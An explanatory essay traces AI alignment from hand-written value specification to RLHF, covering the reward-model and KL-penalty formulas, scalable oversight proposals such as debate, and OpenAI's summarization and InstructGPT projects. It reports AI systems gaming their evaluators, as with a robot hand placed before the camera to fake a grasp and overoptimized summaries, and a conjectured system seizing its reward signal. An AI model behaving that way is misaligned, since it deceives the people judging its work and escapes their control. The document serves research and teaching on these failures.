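# How training on human feedback shifted AI alignment from specifying values to the limits of human judges

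## Why writing down human values looked like the central problem

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Machine learning improves a system by raising a score, which a designer can supply in two broad ways. The designer can write the objective by hand, as a rule or formula that separates good outcomes from bad ones, or can ask people which of the system's outputs they prefer and fit a score to their answers. Between about 2007 and 2017, several writers who shaped the field examined the first approach and found it close to hopeless. The problem of giving a machine an explicit objective that matches what people want is called value specification, or value identification.

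In practice, learning values from people prevailed over writing them down. Between 2020 and 2022, language models trained on people's judgments began to do roughly what users meant, although nobody had specified what people value. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shifted attention to the human judges, who may be careless, biased or unable to tell good work from bad. The shift was less abrupt than this suggests, because the writers who thought it hopeless to write values down also recommended learning them, and the researchers who developed human feedback were worrying about the judges years before the method succeeded.

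### A burning building and a flooded workshop

In November 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* described the Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. In his story, the pump's owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with an aged mother trapped inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner uses a photograph and pattern matching to identify the mother's body, then sets the pump to favor futures in which that body is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, which meets the specification but is not the rescue the owner wanted.

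If the owner forbids explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. If the owner rules that out too, she could still be rescued but left burned or traumatized, or someone else could die in the rescue. A person could quickly rank nearly all of these outcomes but would never think to list them beforehand. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He granted that a finite description of all those judgments exists, since a finite brain produces them, but that description could still be very long.

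The pump has a regret button, a detail that matters more in hindsight. The pump steers hard away from any future in which the owner presses the button, but in the story a flaming beam crushes the owner before they can reach it. A machine can avoid complaints by pleasing people or by preventing them from complaining.

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described the difficulty of programming a goal such as human happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. A definition in other human words isn't enough, because those words also need definitions, until everything is expressed in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Replacing happiness with something easier to detect makes things worse. In an example of Bostrom's retold by IEET, a technology-ethics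 institute, a machine with the goal of making people smile freezes their facial muscles in a permanent grin.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from MIRI, Soares (2015) offered a general explanation of why failures like this should be typical, and not just the result of a badly worded wish. He took up a 2001 proposal to train a recognizer of happy faces and voices and then build a machine that brings about as many of them as possible. The possible outcomes vary in how many human-shaped things look happy, how big those things are on average, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life these go together, because nearly everything that looks like a happy person is one. But the goal depends only on the count, which is highest when the machine makes vast numbers of tiny, cheap animatronic dolls. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem.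 If an objective depends on only k of n variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Patching the goal does not help much, since a machine forbidden to make dolls would still maximize the count in the closest way still allowed.

Most of this is thought experiment, but Soares did cite one laboratory case. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The algorithm turned the printed tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution nobody had thought to rule out.

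The best-remembered example comes from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google in which Soares (2017) imagined Mickey Mouse writing a scoring function for a full cauldron and having his enchanted broom choose actions with high expected scores. The workshop floods, and Soares found two faults. First, the score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, including a dry floor. Second, the broom maximizes an expectation, so even when it puts the chance of a full cauldron at 99.9%, it has reason to add another bucket, which might raise the chance slightly. The second fault makes a modest task open-ended, which is why small omissions in the score do so much damage. The argument therefore has most force against systems that optimize very hard.

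By this time, research plans included the problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section on value specification. Taylor (2016) used "value specification" for research that makes it easier to express intended goals as objective functions. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) ranked the "value loading problem," Bostrom's phrase, as the most important issue within superintelligence. Value loading is broader than value specification because it includes making the right outcomes the machine's goal once someone has identified them.

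### Stating, understanding and pursuing an objective

The computer scientist Ernest Davis was an early dissenter. *Superintelligence 20*, a discussion guide written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him as thinking that learning ethics as contemporary people understand it was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, would need a good grasp of what they consider moral. Davis proposed instructing the machine to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He added that once a machine understands morality, it is hard to see what technical obstacle would stop the machine from following it.

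That last step conflates three problems that need separate answers. The first is stating the right objective, which concerns what the designers put into the machine. Mickey failed at this when he scored fullness but left out the state of the floor. The second is understanding, which concerns what the machine can predict. A broom with a good model of Mickey could predict that a flood would upset him. The third is pursuing the objective, which depends on what drives the machine's behavior, since a broom could predict Mickey's dismay perfectly and still keep pouring.

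Soares used contraception to illustrate the gap between understanding a goal and pursuing it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use birth control anyway. In his 2017 talk, he added that selection applied one simple and very strict criterion, genetic fitness, and still produced creatures that care about love, beauty and good food. Training a machine on even a flawless objective might therefore leave it with different goals. Solving the problem of how to state objectives would not remove this worry.

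In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky wrote that the burning-building story was about the complexity of what a designer must get a superintelligence to want. He rejected the common reading of it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand people. The 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* accepts that MIRI never predicted such a failure. It describes value identification as something narrower and easier to check: having an explicit function that reports the value of any outcome to the people who consult it. A long dispute followed over whether language models now supply such a function.

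These writers mostly recommended building systems that learn human values. Soares observed that nobody can write a rule by hand that recognizes cats in video, but people can build a system that learns to recognize them, and he suggested that values might be learned the same way. He expected this to be hard, because a value learner would have to classify outcomes rather than images, and it was unclear what a data set of outcomes would look like. Training examples can also mislead in ways their makers miss. Soares retold the old parable of a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees but had learned to detect brightness, because the tank photographs were all taken on a cloudy day. In a footnote, he considered the shortcut of using a reward signal under human control, but rejected it for the most capable systems because he thought such a system would behave as intended only until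 it could seize control of the signal.

RLHF is close to that shortcut. It avoids the question about data because people only have to judge pieces of text, not states of the world. The footnote's objection still stands, but it concerns machines much more powerful than the first ones laboratories trained with RLHF.

### How RLHF works

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the task into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. RLHF follows that split. The recipe for language models below comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which takes its comparison method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).

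The engineers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. They sample several answers to the same prompt, and a judge (or evaluator) picks the best one. The judge can be a paid labeler, a user, an expert or another model. Judges compare answers because people struggle to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials.

Next the engineers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, which stands in for human approval. With two answers per prompt, training minimizes

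loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%. A gap of 1 means 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Suppose the gap is 1 and the judge did pick the higher-scoring answer: the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. Had the judge picked the other one, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would pull the two scores closer together or reverse them. Only gaps count. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. (Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four answers at a time, and their formula reduces to this one when there are two.)

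In the last stage the engineers train the language model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They do not use r alone. With π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ for the probability that the starting model gave to it, the reward is

R = r − β log(π/π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, a deduction for drifting from the starting model's output probabilities. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of that logarithm over the model's answers. In an example with β = 0.1, a sensible answer scores r = 2.0, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. Log 20 is about 3.0, so R = 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. A bizarre answer that the reward model happens to overrate scores r = 2.5, but training would have to make it 100,000 times as likely as before. The logarithm is then about 11.5, so R = 2.5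 − 1.15 = 1.35, which is below the sensible answer's R despite the higher raw score.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which an agent training against a frozen reward model kept raising its predicted score while its true game score fell sharply. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the newer model's answers, which Ziegler and colleagues also did.

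For a fixed reward model, training would ideally end at the policy with the highest average R, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Engineers who choose a lower β are therefore placing more trust in the reward model. The formula also shows that, in this idealized form, RLHF only reweights answers the starting model could already give, so much of what looks like a grasp of human wishes must come from the earlier training on text.

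No one in the procedure writes a complete definition of a good answer, although people still write instructions for the labelers and choose who the labelers are. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

### Quality, bias and reach of judges

The reward model predicts judges' choices, so any errors in those choices pass into r. Judges can make errors that need quite different remedies.

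Judges' quality is how carefully and consistently they apply the standard the designers intended. A tired teacher may give a B to an essay that she would have given an A in the morning. Such lapses are mostly noise. If careful judges would choose the better of two answers 95% of the time and tired ones choose it 73% of the time, the gap between the answers' learned scores shrinks from about 3 to about 1. The better answer still scores higher, and with enough comparisons the learned ranking is correct.

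Bias is a systematic preference for unintended features, such as length, confidence or agreement. For example, a patient may trust whichever doctor sounds more certain. Averaging does not remove a bias, and collecting more comparisons only measures it more precisely. Reinforcement learning then produces more of the favored feature. The KL penalty is weak protection here because it guards against a reward model that mispredicts the judges, and this one predicts them accurately.

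The reach of judges is the range of tasks on which they can tell good work from bad at all. A homebuyer can compare two kitchens but can't judge the wiring behind the walls, however long they look. Outside their reach, judges rely on what they can see, so limited reach tends to show up as bias.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "scalable oversight" among five research problems, using an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Ideally, the robot would be scored on how happy the user would be after inspecting its work closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a few detailed evaluations to learn when the easier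 signals can be trusted.

In their version, the problem is mainly that people could judge the work properly but don't have enough time. Two years later, the concern had widened to work that nobody can judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others but can judge them, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The hardest tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. Leike and colleagues gave examples of work out of human reach: machine code, a folded protein, and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. Scalable oversight now covers both problems, and means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably, or don't have time to judge, unaided.

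### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

Three proposals for extending the reach of judges appeared within seven months of 2018.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in May, two AI agents give competing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case until a human picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If one agent recommends a vacation in Bali and the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, the first can reply that expedited service takes two weeks, and the judge needs to assess only that last point.

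In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier subproblems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a version in which a person answers questions with a model's help, engineers train the model to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

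Recursive reward modeling, from Leike and colleagues in November, trains models to help people evaluate other models, then repeats this on harder tasks. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for instance, one would first train assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. A person could then use those reports to rate a novel without reading all of it.

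Recursive reward modeling explicitly assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues conceded that this fails for bare yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but thought that also asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier again. They left open whether the mistakes of one generation of assistants would grow in the next. Debate had theoretical support. With an efficient algorithm in place of the human judge and perfect play by the debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Judging finished answers directly can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues rightly called this an analogy, because human judges tire and can be fooled.

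The 2018 experiments were tiny by comparison. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in algorithmic environments. Irving and colleagues had two agents debate which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier, not a human, and could see only six of the image's pixels. The debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Work on debate continues with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

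## Learning to summarize, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, researchers showed that RLHF could work on simulated robots and video games, and by 2020 they had it working well on summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, ran the projects, the first of them jointly with Google's DeepMind. The training procedure barely changed over those three years, but the judging changed a great deal, mainly because a 2019 attempt produced summaries that the hired judges liked much more than the researchers did.

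### A backflip and a robot hand

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also includes a hand-written formula for teaching the robot to backflip, which rewards backward rotation, and rewards it more the higher the robot is. The formula took two hours to write, longer than people spent judging the robot's attempts, and it produced a flip that worked but looked clumsier than the one learned from their judgments.

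The researchers judged the backflips themselves. For a set of standard tasks, they hired contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and gave an answer every three to five seconds. These tasks had a true score that the agents never saw, which let the researchers compare people with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher score. On Atari games, agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the simulated judge. The researchers suggested that labeling errors, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of work might explain the difference. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than one trained on the game's own score, because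 people gave credit for any progress toward passing a car.

The method made some allowance for careless judges by building into the reward model a 10% chance that a judge answered at random, however obvious the choice.

Even a careful judge can be misled by what the camera shows. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the training method, by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that judges could estimate depth.

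### Smart copiers

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The labeling company Scale AI supplied the human judges.

Training on human comparisons worked well for simple matters of style. In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way, and in another, with vivid physical description. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The researchers also trained a model to score well on an existing positivity classifier built from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

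Summarization, by contrast, used 60,000 comparisons and produced models that Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers." The texts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts, where people often end a long post with their own summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read." The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They were smart in that they skipped useless openings. The Reddit model copied a post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi" or "so."

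The labelers were delighted with this. Their choices on the two sets of texts were:

| Labelers preferred | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model's summary to the human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| The source's first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| The source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary | 55% | 60% |

In the last row, the model trained on 60,000 human judgments narrowly lost to a rule that copies the start of the text.

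Part of the explanation is that the labelers followed their instructions, which told them to penalize information that wasn't in the source and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always true to its source. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, the model trained on human feedback produced 26 accurate ones on Reddit and 29 on news. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced only 8 and 19.

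This doesn't explain why labelers also rejected the human-written summaries, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The paper suggests that labelers in a hurry may have picked whichever summary copied, because they could spot a copied sentence at a glance but had to read carefully to check whether a paraphrase was faithful. OpenAI inferred this from the results and didn't test it directly.

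Quality control was poorly suited to catching such a habit. The researchers collected labels while the model was training and needed answers within about half an hour, so an unreliable worker's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Scale screened freelancers mostly on examples where several of its trusted labelers had agreed, and only occasionally checked their choices against the researchers' own. This screening could catch people who clicked at random, but not a shortcut that the trusted labelers also used.

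The agreement rates also suggest that labelers shared a shortcut, although Ziegler and colleagues report the rates inconsistently. Two authors choosing the best of four texts agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement between authors and labelers on Reddit summaries is 46% in the main text but 38% in an appendix table, which lists 46% as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, since the main text's figure for the happiness task also matches the table's entry for pairs of labelers. If so, the labelers agreed with one another more often than with the authors. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern, whereas random carelessness would tend to produce the opposite, because two careless people disagree more than a careless person and a careful one. The margins of error are wide (five points on the 38%), so this is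 only a hint.

Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. A high score then shows that the model has learned what those people choose, but not that their choices reflect what the designers care about. Training even rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those people work. The paper therefore includes samples so that readers can judge the results.

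The labelers also had no way to raise an alarm. During one run, a coding error reversed the reward but kept the text fluent, so the model learned to write whatever labelers rated lowest. Their instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production.

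### Hiring, training and watching the labelers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with much the same procedure and a similar number of comparisons, about 65,000, but overhauled the judging. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. New labelers went through paid training, where they were told which summary the researchers had picked for some comparisons and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the project, the researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements with them on video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

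Labelers also had to write down how they understood each summary before they saw the post. The stated purpose was to expose ambiguous wording. It must also have made the copying shortcut harder, since labelers couldn't look for copied sentences in a post they hadn't seen.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They included no formula for weighing these qualities against each other, which labelers were expected to learn through practice and feedback. Much of the researchers' definition of a good summary was therefore not written down, and labelers learned it by example.

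The results were much better. Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned by imitating the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%. Feedback training did not increase copying this time. Measured by matching pairs of words, the 6.7-billion-parameter model took 46% of its text from the post, compared with 49% for an imitation-trained model of the same size. The feedback-trained model also wrote decent news summaries without any training on them, though labelers rated them a little below the human-written ones, which were nearly twice as long.

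The models also learned the labelers' tendency to prefer longer summaries, and their summaries grew to the maximum length the task allowed. To measure the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. They then used it to estimate the results for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate over the human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

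Whether a preference for length counts as a bias depends on what the designers wanted, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the reward model favored length more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, while the largest reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

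Stiennon and colleagues also tested harder optimization against an earlier reward model by weakening the KL penalty. As optimization increased, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The most heavily optimized summaries still gave the rough gist of the post, but they were long, misspelled and oddly similar, and many ended with the same rude complaint and a plea for help.

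### Did the judges get better?

On one subset of the 2020 data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 46% or 38% from 2019, because people then chose the best of four summaries, while in 2020 they chose the better of two. Guessing alone would have produced 25% agreement in 2019 and 50% in 2020.

Even after correcting for guesswork, agreement on the best of four summaries isn't comparable with agreement on pairs. Suppose two people can always tell good summaries from bad ones but choose at random between summaries of equal quality. If they choose the best of four summaries, two good and two bad, each picks a good one, and they agree half the time. If they compare the same summaries in pairs, they always agree on the four pairs that contain a good summary and a bad one, and agree half the time on the other two. Their overall agreement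 is (4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 83%. The same judges have gone from 25 points above chance to 33, or from a third of the maximum possible gain over chance to two-thirds. The 2020 figure also leaves out every comparison that either person called a tie. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated agreement between labelers and researchers at 73%.

Agreement rates are safer to compare within each project than between projects. In 2019 the researchers agreed with each other much more often than they agreed with the labelers. By 2020 a trained labeler could substitute for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. On the same subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

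The 2019 warning about evaluating a model with its own trainers still applied. In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that, as far as he could tell, the labelers who supplied the training data also did the final evaluation. People can be expected to prefer a model trained on their own preferences. The agreement figures partly address this concern. On the comparisons behind the 61% result, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, so the researchers would probably have reached a similar verdict. But the researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them, so the result shows only that the model met the researchers' standard, not that other readers would share it. Stiennon and colleagues were open about this, and defined the task as writing summaries that were good according to their own judgment.

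The researchers also looked into a strange finding from 2019, that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The new labelers did too, rating the first three sentences 6.23 on a seven-point scale and the human-written summaries 5.54. The researchers examined a sample of 143 comparisons and found 20 where a labeler had favored the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of those, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The likely reason is that these summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable, so the 2019 labelers may also have been less wrong about news than was thought at the time.

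In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly. This change is some of the best evidence that the judging itself improved, though it isn't conclusive, because Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit data and removed many of the worse human-written summaries.

### What else changed

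Several other differences between the two projects, including bigger models, could explain part of the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the amount of data.

Reinforcement learning also had a different starting point in 2020, a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. The 2019 models that mostly copied sentences from the source text had skipped that step. Ziegler and colleagues had tried including it in 2019, and whole-sentence copying dropped to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. But their labelers preferred the summaries from the model trained without it, so the version that copied less didn't become the main model.

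The 2020 team also stopped collecting labels during training. They sent out a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, froze it, trained the language model, and repeated. This left time to check the labels, so it was partly a change in the judging. It might have been risky, because when researchers in 2017 gathered judgments only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested that the KL penalty, which the 2017 paper doesn't seem to have used, prevents this kind of failure. Another replied that the 2019 project already had the penalty, so it can't explain why the 2020 project went better. The commenters suspected better labels, larger models or both. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these explanations, such as training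 the 2020 models on labels collected the 2019 way.

One result is evidence against crediting everything to careful labelers. When Stiennon and colleagues removed the workers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve, and when they removed low-confidence labels, it got worse. The remaining errors were probably mostly noise by then, and noisy labels still carry some information. This does not mean the 2019 labeling was adequate, because the suspected problem there was a habit that many labelers shared.

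The comparison of 61% against 43% also somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The human feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time, while the supervised model imitated summaries written by Reddit users, whatever their quality. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained to imitate excellent human-written summaries that cost as much to collect as the feedback did. The team said it couldn't afford to collect them.

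Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had thought it reasonably likely that the original method wouldn't work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he called the summarization project the first convincing proof that RLHF works on language models and that it can handle fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and depend on someone's judgment. Summarizing a Reddit post is fuzzy but easy to judge, because a labeler can read the whole post in a minute or two and people broadly agree on what a summary is for. OpenAI cautioned that when people don't agree on what a task is for, researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard, and that the people a model affects should help decide what counts as good.

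## InstructGPT, 2022

The summarization project taught a model one task, but customers used GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI offered online, for many tasks. They asked it for advertisements, stories, baby names and replies to emails, and only about 4% of their requests were for summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same procedure to all of these requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

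GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions because it had only learned to predict the next words of text, mostly from the internet. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, a baking time and temperature. InstructGPT also wrote the baking step, but then listed the ingredients, with some made-up quantities.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because the project needed plain instructions to start with and customers rarely gave GPT-3 any. OpenAI released an early model trained this way in January 2021, and most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers' requests to it.

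In the second stage, the engineers sampled between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, and a labeler ranked them. A ranking orders every pair of answers, and K answers make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The rankings therefore contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the engineers dropped. Ranking also saves labor because the labeler reads nine texts, whereas 36 separate comparisons would involve reading 72.

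Many of the pairs share an answer, so they hold less information than their number suggests. When the engineers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times and overfitted, learning quirks of its training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs in one step and averaging the loss over them. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the answers of a model with 175 billion, because a larger one took more compute and was unstable to train.

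The third stage was reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a KL penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model. This stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and needed no new labels.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and rank answers. Candidates had to flag toxic, violent or otherwise sensitive text, rank answers, and write careful replies to delicate prompts. The researchers mostly chose people who agreed with them on at least 75% of the flagging and ranking.

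### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

GPT-3 does better when a prompt begins with examples of instructions and good responses. To make the comparison fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and they used the reward model to choose among the candidates. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with the chosen text. It also won 73% against a 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated the contractors' answers, so the rankings added a good deal to what the model learned from examples.

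Another comparison suggests why human judgment was so useful. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Academic collections favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which are fuzzy tasks.

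InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, labelers found invented content in 21% of its answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

The evidence on general factual accuracy is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models trained to grade the answers rated 25% of GPT-3's as both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. Human raters saw only a small improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out that the automatic grades overstated the gains. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint's summary of results that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS conference version they wrote only "more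 often."

Social bias hardly changed. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she," and calculated how strongly the model favored one version. Scores run from 0, for a model that is certain of one version, to 1 bit, for a model with no preference. On one set of pairs GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, about the score of a model that gives one sentence in every pair a 79% chance. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696, which counts as more bias. But the score shows only how certain a model is, not whether it leans toward the stereotype, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the direction.

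Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it wrote about the same number as GPT-3. When instructed to write the most biased and offensive text possible, it produced considerably more toxic output than GPT-3.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of aligning an AI system compared with leaving it unaligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The tax matters because developers may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models less capable.

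These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with counting and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

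The last column is InstructGPT itself. During reinforcement learning, the engineers also had the model keep practicing its original task of predicting text from GPT-3's training data. If R is the reward after the KL penalty and π(x) is the probability the model gives to a passage x, training maximized

(average R on customers' prompts) + γ × (average log π(x) on original text),

with γ = 27.8. This recovered most of the losses on SQuADv2 and translation, and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. It barely helped on DROP, although with worked examples in the prompt InstructGPT came within two points of GPT-3. The model that only imitated contractors' answers scored 15.8 on DROP, so much of that loss can arise without any reinforcement learning.

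A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size didn't fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the answers to customers scored much worse. This is probably because the penalty only restrains what the model writes in reply to customers' prompts, while training on the original text exercises everything else GPT-3 had learned.

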